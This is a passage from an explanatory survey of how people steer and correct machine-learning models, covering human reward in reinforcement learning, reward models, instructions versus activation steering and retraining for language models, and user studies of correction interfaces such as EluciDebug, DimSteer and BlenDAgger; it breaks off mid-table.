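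Marking individual pixels is also unnatural for people, and often nobody knows the right reasons in advance. For these cases, Ross and colleagues suggest training a model, marking whatever it relied on most as irrelevant, training another, and repeating. An expert can then choose among several models that are accurate for different reasons. On the digits, the first repetition recovered ordinary accuracy, though a later model began to use the patches again. In *Right for Better Reasons*, Shao, Skryagin and colleagues later applied similar constraints to influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributes to a prediction.

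### How praise can teach an agent to avoid the goal

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. A person can supply the rewards by pressing one key for praise (+1) and another for punishment (−1). The agent tries to maximize its return:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. At 0 the agent considers only the next reward, and at 1 it counts all future rewards in full.

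People tend to give more praise than punishment when they train an agent, which causes problems when the discount factor γ is high, meaning that the agent gives more weight to future rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone checked the records of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five of them gave more praise than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Some of those 45 trained Tetris agents that could barely clear a line.

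Suppose an agent can reach its goal in 19 steps, after which the task ends and the rewards stop. It can also walk in circles, where the trainer praises steps in the right direction and punishes some of the others, giving an average reward of 0.5 per step. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, circling forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, while going straight to the goal is worth only about 17, even if the trainer praises every step. If γ is 0.9, circling is worth 5 and reaching the goal about 8.6, so the agent goes to the goal. If γ is 1, circling has infinite value, and no amount of praise at the goal can make going there worth more. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem.

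Knox and Stone tested it first with models of how 19 trainers had rewarded the simulated car. With the discount factor γ at 1, all 19 agents that learned from these models ended up with the worst possible performance, as did 18 of them with γ at 0.99. All 19 collected more predicted praise with γ at 1 than at 0. But the trainers had been teaching an agent with γ at 0, and might have behaved differently with a more farsighted one. Knox and Stone therefore recruited 42 people online to guide an agent through a grid, with each person's agent using one of five discount factors. Some trainers adapted, including one who noticed that the agent responded only to punishment, but success still declined as γ rose.

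Setting γ to 0 avoids the problem, but the agent then learns only which action earns praise in each situation. If something blocks its usual path, it cannot work out another because it has not learned what the goal is. In *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, Knox and Stone found a partial solution by making the task continuous, so that reaching the goal no longer ends the supply of rewards. Their agents then learned successfully from praise while still valuing future rewards. But the excess of praise caused trouble again when the agents updated their estimates more often for nearby states than for distant ones, as may be necessary in larger problems.

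It can also be unclear whether a reward refers to a past action or a future one. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people taught a simulated cook to bake a cake. They were supposed to reward what the cook had just done, but they also rewarded objects they wanted it to use next, such as an empty bowl within its reach. The cook learned significantly better once the researchers gave people a separate way to guide its next action.

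### Comparisons and the reward model

Asking people to compare answers removes some of the bias toward praise, because a person who likes both answers still has to pick one. A reward model gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula turns the scores into a prediction of which answer a person will choose:

Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

If options A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person picks A is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if A leads by 1 and 0.88 if A leads by 2. Training adjusts the scores to make people's choices more probable. If A leads by 2 and a person picks A, the scores hardly change. If the person picks B, they change about seven times as much, in the other direction. Improbable choices therefore change the model most, including those that people make by mistake.

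Developers can get many comparisons from one ranking task. Shi (2026) explains in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators ranked four to nine answers to the same request. A ranking of K answers contains K × (K − 1) / 2 pairs, so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. Because the pairs from one request overlap heavily, OpenAI trained on them all together to reduce overfitting.

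A comparison does not record why a person preferred an answer, which could have been more accurate or just more polite. When people compare short clips of an agent's behavior, they probably also consider what they expect the agent to do next, but a formula that only adds up the rewards within each clip leaves this out.

Pooling comparisons can also erase a minority's preference. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer a short answer and 40 prefer a long one. The reward model fits these choices best by scoring the short answer about 0.4 higher. A language model trained only to get the highest score would then give everyone the short answer, even though 40 people preferred the long one. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pooled comparisons, but this still loses individual preferences.

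### Four ways to change a language model

A user who wants a chatbot to behave differently can ask it to, or rely on a note saved from an earlier conversation. The developer can also shift the model's internal activations while it runs, or retrain it.

| Method | Who is affected | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | One user, in one conversation | While it remains in the conversation, often with less effect over time | Remove it or start a new conversation |
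| Stored note | One user, across conversations | Until someone deletes it | Delete it |
| Activation shift | Any conversation in which the developer applies it | While it is active, and sometimes longer | Switch it off, though text already written remains |
| Retraining | Everyone who uses the retrained model | Until the developer replaces or retrains the model | Return to an earlier version |

An instruction becomes part of the text that the model processes each time it produces another word, but it does not change the model's weights. The model draws on earlier parts of the conversation through a mechanism called attention. The instruction's influence can weaken as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research that found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds of conversation. However, experiments in *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift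 levels off and that reminders reduce it.

Asking a chatbot whether it remembers an instruction is a poor way to check whether it will follow that instruction. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested seven models on constraints such as keeping to a format or a role. By a strict measure, the models retained between 62.4% and 100% of the constraints. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still recall the constraint but had stopped applying it.

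A stored note carries a user's input into later conversations, which don't contain the earlier one. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) gives the example of a user who says on Monday that she can't stand jazz, and who shouldn't be given a jazz playlist on Friday. A program can save her statement as text and add it to later prompts, in effect repeating it for her. The model then uses attention to determine how the note applies to each new question. Her dislike matters if she asks for a playlist or a bar with live music, but not if she asks for help with her taxes. The note has no effect if the program fails to retrieve it.

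Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes each token, a word or part of a word. To find a shift that makes answers more polite, a developer averages the activations for polite examples and subtracts the average for rude ones. The result is a direction, and the developer adds some multiple of it while the model runs:

new activation = old activation + λ × direction

If one of the numbers averages 0.8 for polite text and 0.3 for rude text, the direction's value in that position is 0.5, and setting λ to 2 adds 1 to the number. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) applied this method to one layer of a Llama model and tested 50 behaviors, from personality traits to writing styles. *FleetPilot* (2026) uses it to personalize a model, deriving directions from a user's past exchanges and choosing among them to suit the current request. Users of a commercial chatbot generally can't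 access the activations, so they depend on the developer to provide a control such as a slider.

Developers often apply the shift at every token, which can make the model worse at other things. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) applied it only briefly, starting at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, shifting one token or five often preserved much of the effect with less damage to general ability. The brief shift also influenced how a model formatted its final answer after long reasoning. In one example, the shifted model began with "Sorry" and then refused a dangerous request with no further intervention. It is unclear whether the effect persists through the model's internal state or through the words it has already produced. If the words carry it, switching off the shift mid-conversation won't fully undo the effect.

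Plain instructions still work better for many purposes. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that prompting beat activation shifts overall. The shifts could match or outperform prompting for broad traits but fell further behind as requests became more specific. A likely reason, according to *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), is that common methods of shifting activations do not reproduce the way a prompt strongly affects some tokens and barely affects others. Training shifts to imitate prompts narrowed the gap.

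In Zhu and Zhu's tests, prompting did well on politeness and on putting mathematical answers in a box, which models tend to do anyway. Activation shifts did better when the model had to refuse harmful requests or, contrary to its habit, write the answer in plain text. A user with a detailed request is probably better off stating it in words, while a developer trying to override a strong habit may do better with a shift. *DIAL* (2026) tested a trained shift in conversations of up to ten turns and found that its effect outlasted that of a single instruction. When the condition was restated at each turn for every method, combining instructions with the shift worked best.

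Retraining changes the weights, so its effects can reach people who never gave any feedback. A user's ratings enter the training data along with many other people's, and she cannot undo their effect by deleting a message. The developer can restore an earlier version of the model, but this also discards everything else the model gained from the training. A method called LoRA requires less computation and trains a small set of additional weights, which the developer can remove, leaving the original model intact.

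Even after its weights are changed, a model may need a repeated instruction to show the new behavior. *DIAL* included a LoRA version trained to follow a short line naming the desired trait. When that line appeared only in the first turn, the trait disappeared from the second turn onward.

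## Interface features for steering and correction, and the studies that tested them

Users can change a model only through the controls its interface gives them. An email user can't edit a table of word counts, but she can drag a word's bar upwards if the program shows one and she can work out which word needs it. Researchers have tested many such controls. Amershi and colleagues review the early ones, but they ran several of the tests themselves and usually report outcomes without sample sizes.

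### Seeing how good the model is

After each round of training, a user has to decide whether the model is good enough and, if not, what to label next. The standard display ranks every unlabeled item by the model's score, which is a slow way to judge quality and doesn't show which items are worth labeling.

CueFlik is a program that learns to recognize a kind of picture from examples that a person labels. Amershi and colleagues compared a display of its full ranking of pictures with a shorter one that showed only the pictures CueFlik was most certain did or did not belong. They report that people judged the model faster with the shorter display and trained significantly better models.

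Best and worst matches are less useful for deciding what to label next, because another label adds little when the model is already certain about a picture and right. A later version of CueFlik therefore offered overviews, which summarized the model's quality and included pictures whose labels would improve the model more. People trained better models with the overviews than with the best and worst matches.

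People comparing a chatbot's answers face a similar problem, because two long answers are hard to hold in mind. Shi describes DxHF, an interface that uses a language model to break both answers into separate claims. It fades the less relevant claims and links similar ones, and the annotator then picks an answer as usual. Another tool, for judging how simulated agents move, groups recorded behaviors so that a person can prefer one whole group to another. A choice between a group of five and a group of four covers up to 20 pairs. The saving depends on the groups being uniform, since a good behavior in the rejected group would count as a bad one.

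### Trying things out and taking them back

A label can make a model worse, and the user may not notice until several labels later. CueFlik's designers added a history view that showed how the model had changed, and let people undo and redo actions, remove labels, or return to an earlier model. Amershi and colleagues found that people with these features performed more actions but reached better final models in the same amount of time. One participant compared training without them to typing without a backspace key. People also tend to keep training a model past its best point, and a history offers some protection because they can return to the better version.

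EnsembleMatrix lets people experiment with combinations of models instead of individual labels. An ensemble is a classifier that combines the predictions of several others, often by taking a weighted sum of their scores. Suppose one model scores a picture 0.6 for "cup" and 0.4 for "bowl", while another scores it 0.2 and 0.8. With equal weights, the ensemble scores "cup" at 0.4 and "bowl" at 0.6, so it predicts "bowl". With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the scores are 0.52 and 0.48, so it predicts "cup".

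Finding good weights for an ensemble of models by hand takes a lot of trial and error. In EnsembleMatrix, a person moves a point around a two-dimensional control to set all the models' weights at once, and watches the confusion matrix change. They can also split the matrix and choose different weights for different groups of classes. In a one-hour session, participants built ensembles about as good as the best published ones for the same data. Amershi and colleagues note that the participants ranged from novices to experts. The feature still suits practitioners better than end users, because most end users will never have several trained models to combine.

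### Deciding when the system asks

Besides the robot that waited for its teacher to invite questions, Cakmak and colleagues tested one that decided for itself when to ask, based on how good the teacher's examples were and how likely the teacher was to find a useful one by chance. It learned just as fast, and people found lessons with either robot more balanced and less frustrating than constant questioning. They still preferred to invite the questions themselves because this left them in full control. However, a teacher who never invites questions would presumably lose the benefit of them.

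The content of a system's question matters as well as its timing. Amershi and colleagues describe two studies by Rosenthal and Dey, who varied what people saw when a system asked them for a label. Some participants sorted strangers' emails or judged whether a stranger was interruptible, and others labeled sensor recordings of their own physical activity. In both studies, people labeled most accurately when the system showed them enough context and its guess, but not how uncertain it was.

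### Asking why

A user who disagrees with a prediction may want to know the reason for it before trying to correct it. *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) describes an email program that answers nine questions, such as why a message will or won't go to a particular folder. To choose the questions, the researchers wrote a small grammar that generated every possible question about messages, folders and words, then discarded duplicates and questions about things the program could not do.

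Every question has a written answer, and three also open a chart with a movable bar for each word. The bar's position between "Required" and "Forbidden" shows how likely the word is to appear in that folder's messages. In the researchers' own example, the program has put a message about computer systems in the Resumes folder. The user asks why it isn't in Systems, and the chart shows two bars for each word, one per folder. She sees that "please" counts equally towards both, although she rarely sees it in messages from the systems group, so she drags its Systems bar down. The program immediately recalculates its prediction for every message in the inbox and highlights those that have changed. The message stays in Resumes because adjusting one word isn't enough to move it.

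Kulesza and colleagues watched 22 students with no computer science background use the program for 40 minutes to find out where people get stuck. The students worked in pairs so that they would talk through what they were doing. They had to sort 50 Enron emails into five folders. The program didn't learn from messages they dragged into folders, so they had to teach it through the bars.

Each pair ran into an average of 29 obstacles while filing about 16 messages. Choosing what to change accounted for 40% of the obstacles, understandably, since the emails contained about 6,000 different words. Another 28% concerned how changes combined, as when adjusting one word unexpectedly moved several other messages. Only 12% concerned which way, or how far, to move a bar. Obstacles were as common at the end of the session as at the beginning, so practice did not help much.

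When a pair of students had trouble choosing a word, they had trouble choosing again immediately afterwards nearly a fifth of the time. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that two or three such failures in a row would make many people give up at home, unpaid and without a partner. The students most often wanted concrete advice on how to fix a prediction, including which word to change, by how much, and what would happen if they did, which accounted for 42% of their requests for information. An explanation of the program's reasoning only partly answers these requests.

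The students also approached the task differently. The six pairs of women adjusted 106 different words between them and filed an average of 13 messages per session, while the five pairs of men adjusted 62 and filed about 20. The women's pairs had more trouble choosing words (14 obstacles per session, compared with 9). Lower confidence may partly explain this, since the women began less confident and less confident participants met more obstacles. With only 11 pairs, the study provides stronger evidence that both thorough and quick strategies exist than that women and men differ in which they use.

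Amershi and colleagues report that most of the students in their study significantly improved the accuracy of their classifiers. But the study had no comparison group, and the researchers had told the students that there was no correct way to file the messages. The study was designed to find obstacles, and it is much more informative about those than about accuracy.

### Seven principles for explaining and correcting

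*Principles of Explanatory Debugging*, by Kulesza and colleagues, turns such findings into advice for designers. In explanatory debugging, a program explains its predictions, and the user corrects the program by changing the explanation. The first three principles below cover the explanation, and the rest cover the correction.

| Principle | What the designer should do | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
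| Be sound | Describe the model as it really works, without simplifying it | People distrust the least truthful explanations and pay them less attention |
| Be complete | Include everything the model uses and how its parts interact | People understood a system best when they had the fullest explanations |
| Don't overwhelm | Keep explanations concrete and easy to follow | People stop reading if the effort is too great |
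| Be actionable | Let people make corrections in the explanation itself | People ignore explanations that have no clear use |
| Be reversible | Make it easy to undo a change | Feedback can make predictions worse |
| Always honor feedback | Make sure that a correction has an effect | Users of learning thermostats gave up on ones that seemed to ignore them |
| Show incremental changes | Make even small effects visible | People keep going if they can see that their work is helping |

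Making an explanation sound and complete conflicts with the need not to overwhelm users. A designer can explain a neural network as if it were a decision tree, but that explanation is unsound because it describes a different model. Listing only the ten most important of 10,000 features makes an explanation incomplete. Kulesza and colleagues prefer to choose a model simple enough to explain in full.

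EluciDebug, the email program with the adjustable word counts, explains each prediction with a cloud of the message's words. A word's color shows which folder it makes more likely, and its size shows how strong the effect is. Below the cloud, a bar chart compares the sizes of the two folders, and the program shows how the words and folder sizes together determine its certainty. It also uses far fewer words than it could, so that people don't have to search through thousands of them as the students had done.

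Following users' feedback can make a model less accurate. In an earlier program, the research group used an algorithm that combined the user's setting for a word with its own estimate. This could limit the effect of users' mistakes, but people found it frustrating because the program did not appear to follow their instructions. Always following the user removes that protection, which is one reason being able to undo changes matters.

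The evidence for the principles varies in strength. The case for soundness, for example, rests partly on a correlation between how well people understood a system and how well they could control it. Better explanations may well improve control, but some people are probably better at both. The principles also suit small models like EluciDebug's better than the large language models many people use now, which have far too many weights for an explanation to be both complete and readable.

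### Saying more than a label

In 2007, Stumpf and colleagues studied what feedback people would give a classifier if the interface did not limit them. They showed participants an email sorter's explanations on paper, so that nobody would mistake the sorter for a finished product, and asked for any comments that might correct its mistakes. Participants made about 500 comments, in which they suggested new features, said that some features should count for more or less, and corrected the way the sorter extracted information from the text.

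The group later built a working classifier that accepted simple corrections of the kind users had wanted to give. The researchers saw potential for better predictions, but some users' corrections made the predictions worse.

In *Eliciting Model Steering Interactions from Users via Data and Visual Design Probes*, Crisan, Shang and Brochu (2023) asked a similar question of 20 people who regularly work with data. Participants saw a table and three charts of 50 films that a model had supposedly sorted by genre, with some deliberate errors. They could move, recolor or resize anything, and a researcher altered the charts by hand to simulate the model's response.

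The participants used 43 combinations of what to change and how to change it. Almost all of them gave some films more than one genre, although the model allowed only one. One person added a column of weights to show which films the model should prioritize. These participants rejected the model's categories and priorities, which they could not have done by choosing a different label from the existing list. Two participants changed nothing: one was concerned about introducing bias, and the other thought writing code was a better way to steer a model.

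Nearly all the participants also wanted the model to update after a series of changes rather than after each one. This mildly challenges the idea that interactive machine learning should respond to each input at once. However, a manual update could take up to a minute, and people might have wanted more frequent updates from a faster system.

Recommendations make it easier for people to give richer feedback, because they can respond to a near miss instead of describing what they want from scratch. Researchers added this kind of feedback to MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Using tags that other users had applied to films, a user could ask for something "like this, but less violent", or "more cerebral", and the site looked for similar films that fitted the request. Amershi and colleagues report that 89% of study participants liked the feature and 79% wanted the site to keep it. These figures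 don't establish that the feature helped people find better films.

Language models make it possible to correct a system in ordinary words. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, which does this for a robot arm. The robot scores each possible path by adding up features, such as its distance from various objects:

score = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

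Demonstrations can be used to learn the weights, but they do not show which features should be on the list. For example, a path that avoids a laptop may also happen to avoid a bowl. If the user types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX uses a language model to add distance from the laptop as a feature, broaden it to cover all electronics, and remove the bowl feature. The weights are then learned from demonstrations.

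Researchers gave twelve people a preference to teach a simulated robot arm, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The participants typed corrections through five rounds with each of three methods. They rated FLEX higher than a method that could only add features, for its performance, capturing their intent and avoiding unintended consequences. Its one significant advantage over a method that could only remove features was in capturing intent. FLEX relies on a language model's common sense, so it handles widely shared preferences but struggles with personal or unusual ones, which are arguably where people most need a correction tool. It also ignores what a correction implies about how much each feature should matter. If someone asks the robot to stay "even further" from the laptop, FLEX identifies only that the laptop is relevant.

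### Which feature made the difference

Crisan and colleagues discuss an "attribution problem" in studies of complete prototypes, where researchers may credit the whole system with a result without knowing which part caused it. EluciDebug, for example, combines explanations, word-level corrections and undo, so if people do better with it than with an ordinary email sorter, any of the three could be the reason. The same problem applies to CueFlik's history view, which simultaneously added several ways to revise a model.

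Testing one feature at a time avoids this problem but leaves others. A control that works well by itself may confuse people when it appears alongside five others, or duplicate something they can already do. In a session of an hour or less, participants try each control because the researcher has asked them to. At home they would weigh the effort of using it against the effort it saves, as Blackwell's attention-investment model predicts, and might stop using a feature they had liked on the first day. A single session also can't show what happens as corrections accumulate. A user who has corrected her email sorter for a year may have given it contradictory instructions, or changed jobs, and may no longer remember which corrections to undo.

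### Sliders for a language model

A chatbot user normally steers by typing another instruction, which is difficult for someone who feels that a draft is wrong but can't say why. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes a writing tool that suggests directions for revision and gives each one a slider. To find these directions, the tool writes 30 drafts for the same prompt and records the average of the model's internal activations for each. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find up to three directions in which the drafts vary most. A second language model compares the drafts at either end of each direction and names the slider. For a team announcement, the sliders were formality, enthusiasm and tone.

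Moving a slider in DimSteer shifts the model's activations while it writes a new draft. The shift is scaled to the activation, so a slider value of 0.5 adds a shift half as large as the activation. The sliders run from −1.5 to 1.5, and the shifts from several sliders add together. Users can also reset a slider, highlight what has changed in the text, or type a word to create a new slider.

Sixteen people who used AI writing tools at least a few times a week revised the same five drafts twice, once by prompting and once with sliders. Tasks took an average of 5.7 minutes with prompts and 3.2 minutes with sliders, although people made slightly more changes with the sliders. On a seven-point scale, the median effort rating was 6 with prompts and 2 with sliders, and the median frustration rating was 5 with prompts and 2 with sliders. People rated their success equally high with both.

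Less effort did not mean a greater sense of control, as nine people felt more in control with the sliders and seven with prompts. For their own writing, eight would use sliders and eight would use prompts. Those who preferred prompts liked being free to explain exactly what they wanted. They lacked that freedom in the slider condition because Mallavarapu and Gu asked people to rely on the sliders so they could test the sliders separately. Several participants asked to use both, which the full tool allows.

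Fifteen of the 16 participants said they would not have thought to ask for the changes the sliders offered, though all of them considered the changes worth making. One wanted a storm to feel more uncomfortable but could not find the word for it until a slider called "Dissonance" appeared. But the labels were only roughly accurate. When asked whether a slider changed only what its label described, participants gave a median rating of 4.5 out of 7. Most turned on the highlighting to check, which supports the principle of making changes visible.

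DimSteer supplies both sliders and ideas for revision, so the comparison with prompting could not separate their effects. To test the ideas separately, Mallavarapu and Gu showed eight more people the names of DimSteer's sliders next to names that a commercial chatbot had suggested. People preferred DimSteer's set in 21 of 32 comparisons. Individually, the chatbot's suggestions were useful slightly more often (84%, compared with 81%), but DimSteer's were more often both useful and unexpected (29%, compared with 17%). A simpler tool that asks a chatbot for ideas might provide much of the same benefit, but nobody used the chatbot's sliders to revise a text. No independent judges evaluated the finished texts. Both the DimSteer and prompting conditions used a small model with about four billion weights, and a stronger one might have needed fewer prompts to get a draft right.

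### Settling the plan before an agent starts

Many people now hand a whole task to an AI agent, such as building a website from a one-line request. They can edit the plan, interrupt the agent or approve each step, and misunderstandings are usually easiest to correct before the work begins. But writing out a full plan is hard for someone who doesn't know what a website needs. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proposes splitting the plan into small questions.

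Their system turns the request into a tree of topics, such as the site's main functions or the design of its pages. For each topic, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them. She can also answer that she doesn't care or doesn't know. The system then summarizes her preferences on that topic and revises the rest of the tree to fit them. When it has covered every topic, it writes a requirements document for the agent to follow.

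Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 37 website projects with another language model playing the user. It had the desired requirements to hand but answered as a non-expert would. The score was the share of those requirements that the finished document met:

| Model writing the document | Coding agent, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Small questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
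| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The headline improvement of 54% is for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared with ordinary conversation, which did worse than asking no questions. Compared with the coding agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 19% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained under 4%. GPT-5 gained 39%. The value of the questions therefore depends heavily on the model and the alternative. All three models date from 2025.

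A simulated user also doesn't get bored, so simulations can't measure how many questions a real user would answer. In the human test, one non-expert worked through ten projects from requirements the researchers supplied. The scores rose as the user answered more questions, and the user reported having detailed control. This shows that a person can work with the system, but not how much users differ or how many would finish the questions.

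Zhou and colleagues used "don't care" answers to train a smaller model, penalizing it for asking questions that the simulated user didn't care about. The model asked fewer of them, and its average score rose slightly, from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding rewards for document quality raised it to 0.559. But users may dismiss useful questions. For example, they may not care about a security setting until something goes wrong. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the system could amplify an early misunderstanding, because it builds on the preferences it has already recorded.

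### Interrupting a robot at work

When a robot arm makes a mistake, a person can take over, guide it through the difficult part and let go. The recorded correction becomes training data. In the usual method, HG-DAgger, the person has complete control during the interruption, which can be jerky and tiring. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, tested a way to share control instead. The arm's movement is a mixture of two commands:

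movement = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's command

The robot's share, α, is higher when the two commands point in similar directions and when the situation resembles the robot's training data. It is lower when the person pushes hard. BlenDAgger calculates it as

α = f(similarity) × f(confidence), where f(w) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(w − M − 0.5)</sup>)

M is the strength of the person's push, from 0 to 1. If similarity and confidence are both 0.9, a push of 0.1 leaves the robot with about 91% of the control, while a push of 0.8 gives the person nearly all of it. The program also smooths α over time so the person doesn't feel a sudden change.

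Even an equal split of control between the person and the robot improved what the robot learned on one simulated task, but the person then needed 1.15 seconds to get the arm moving roughly as commanded, a delay that someone interrupting a robot to prevent a spill would notice. With the adjustable mixture, this took 0.20 seconds, close to the 0.15 seconds when the person had full control.

Fourteen people with little experience of robots tried both methods, scooping almonds into a bag or putting a can in a cupboard. They finished faster with shared control and spent less time intervening. The study found no clear difference in workload but could not rule one out. By the researchers' measurements, control passed between person and robot more smoothly with shared control, but participants did not perceive it as smoother.

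The robot learned less from these novices than from two expert demonstrators on the research team. After five rounds of corrections from the experts, it succeeded at the almond task 50% of the time when they had used shared control and 15% when they had used full control. For the cupboard task, the figures were 70% and 40%. The novices' shared-control data also improved the robot on both tasks, but by less, while their full-control data reduced its success at the almond task to zero.

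## Experiments on whether users' corrections make models more accurate

In one experiment, the same novices made a robot arm better or worse at scooping almonds, depending on how they gave their corrections. Results from experiments with text and medical records are just as mixed. In some, people with no training in machine learning improved a model within minutes, while in others even people who had built models made no measurable difference.

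Almost any correction changes a model, so researchers have to show that the change helps on new cases that the user could not have tailored the model to. A corrected model may also beat an uncorrected one simply because someone put more work into it. If a user spent half an hour adjusting the words a model relies on, a fairer comparison is with a model whose user spent that time labeling messages.

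### Half an hour with EluciDebug

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug, their email program with adjustable words, on 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. Forty of them used the full version, which explained its predictions and let them add, remove or adjust words as well as label messages. The other 37 used a version that only let them label messages, without explaining its predictions. Everyone sorted messages from two online discussion groups, one about hockey and one about baseball. They started with five labeled messages in each folder and 1,185 unlabeled ones, and had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

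People with the full version added an average of 34.5 words, removed 8.2, made 18.3 adjustments to a word's importance, and labeled 47 messages. The label-only group labeled 182. By the end, the full version's models had an average F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the label-only models. Each action also raised F1 more in the full version, by about 0.0034 compared with 0.0016.

However, the label-only models were at a disadvantage because they could use only ten words. Both versions started with the ten words that best separated the two topics in the labeled messages. The label-only program chose its ten again after every label, while people with the full version could add as many words as they liked and ended up with about 36 on average. Kulesza and colleagues had chosen ten because their tests showed no improvement between 10 and 50 words. When they later recalculated the results using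 every word in the messages each person had labeled, the order reversed, with the label-only group averaging 0.94 and the full-version group 0.87.

The recalculation used only people's labels, not their changes to words. The full-version group's 47 labels alone were therefore enough for an F1 of 0.87, slightly above the 0.85 the group had reached with labels and word changes combined. A program that used every word from the start might have worked as well for them with less effort. The explanations may still have helped them choose which messages to label. The label-only group came out ahead by labelling more messages, but it was never ahead after the same number of actions, up to 100.

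The word controls also seem to have drawn people away from labeling. Three people with the full version labeled no messages, while the least active person in the other group labeled 56, more than the average for people with the full version.

Kulesza and colleagues also tested how well people understood the program. The full-version group scored 15.8 out of 24 and the label-only group scored 10.4. People with higher scores tended to have better models, but the correlation was weak (0.28). It is also hard to interpret because it pools both groups, and the full-version group had both the explanations and the better controls.

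Kulesza and colleagues do not describe a separate set of messages for testing the models. Wu and colleagues list EluciDebug among several programs that lack a development set, and warn that people using such programs can fit the test data without any sign of a problem. This could have inflated both groups' scores, but perhaps more so for the group using the full version, which gave people more ways to tailor a model to the messages they saw.

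### Practitioners who improved only the score they could see

Wu and colleagues recruited 25 students and researchers who had studied machine learning or built models. They gave each participant a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative using a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each model learned from 400 reviews, with another 100 as a development set. The test set was a further 2,500 reviews that nobody saw.

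The model used about 6,460 words and short phrases. Participants judged 56 of the most informative words, one at a time. For each word, they saw some examples of its use and the model's F1 scores on the development set with and without the word. If a participant called the word irrelevant, the program removed it and retrained the model before showing the next word.

Average F1 on the development set rose from 0.767 to 0.807. On the test set it fell from 0.774 to 0.763, a change that Wu and colleagues found was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The improvement people saw on the screen therefore did not carry over to new reviews, though the experiment does not show that they made their models worse. The development set had only 100 reviews, so a few lucky removals could produce an increase of 0.04 by getting roughly four more reviews right.

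Participants considered more than the score when deciding which words to remove. They removed about 28 words each, and the score favored removing only about half of those. Afterwards, they rated the importance of their own knowledge of the words at 4.2 out of 5 and that of the score at 2.0. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues showed 100 online workers invented scores that sometimes conflicted with the words' meanings. The workers also gave more weight to meaning, and they took longer when the two conflicted.

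The design gave participants few ways to use this knowledge. They could only delete words from the model, and the program had picked those words because they were informative. Calling a word relevant changed nothing because the word was already in the model. Someone who knew that "awful" was decisive could not give it more weight or add a telling phrase that the model lacked.

To find out whether the result held more widely, Wu and colleagues ran 97,200 simulations. They varied six things:

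| What varied | Settings |
| --- | --- |
| Reason for accepting a change | The word's emotional force, the development score, or a mixture that imitated the 25 participants |
| Type of change | Deleting words, replacing a word with phrases that contain it, or fixing misclassified documents |
| Data | Film reviews, tweets, or emails that might be spam |
| Number of examples | 500, 1,000 or 5,000 |
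| Algorithm | Logistic regression, support vector machine or random forest |
| Guard against overfitting | Four strengths |

Wu and colleagues ran each of the 972 combinations of these settings 100 times. A simulated user kept making changes until it had rejected 1,000 in a row, so fatigue could not explain a poor result.

None of the three reasons for accepting a change reliably made the models better or worse overall. The changes improved the models slightly on average with 500 examples, had no clear effect with 1,000, and made them worse with 5,000. In a smaller trial with only five examples, the changes helped, but the models were still close to guessing. More data raised the final scores far more than changing the words did, and Wu and colleagues suggest that users' time may be better spent on labeling.

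Wu and colleagues are careful not to overgeneralize from their results, and they say explicitly that they are not dismissing interactive machine learning. All the tasks involved sorting text into two classes. The simulated users took their knowledge from a dictionary that scores words out of context, so "Oscar" counted as neutral even though it is high praise in a film review. The human participants had no personal stake in the model, saw little explanation of how it worked, and used a program that applied every judgment literally.

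### A few examples and a few words

The most favorable results come from models that have hardly any data. In *InterActive Feature Selection*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones first tested an ideal case, in which an oracle used the labels of a large collection of documents to pick out the most informative words. On a collection of newsgroup messages, a model with seven labeled documents had an average F1 of 0.07 using all the words and 0.22 using only the oracle's choices. With 22 documents, the scores were 0.21 and 0.29. When a model has only seven documents, many words will have appeared in just one class by chance, and the model cannot distinguish these from the words that matter. With more labels, it can distinguish them without help, and a larger vocabulary becomes an advantage.

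Raghavan and colleagues then asked eight people to judge whether individual words were relevant to a topic. The participants identified 65% of the oracle's top 20 words on average, compared with 38% for a model with 50 labeled documents. Judging a word took 2.8 seconds and labeling a document took 14.3, so a person could judge about five words in the time needed to label one document.

Raghavan and colleagues used these recorded answers to simulate a user who labels documents and also points out relevant words. The program multiplied the values of those words by ten, which encourages the model to rely on them. The table shows the resulting F1 scores:

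| Task | 7 documents, labels only | 7 documents, labels and words | 22 documents, labels only | 22 documents, labels and words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
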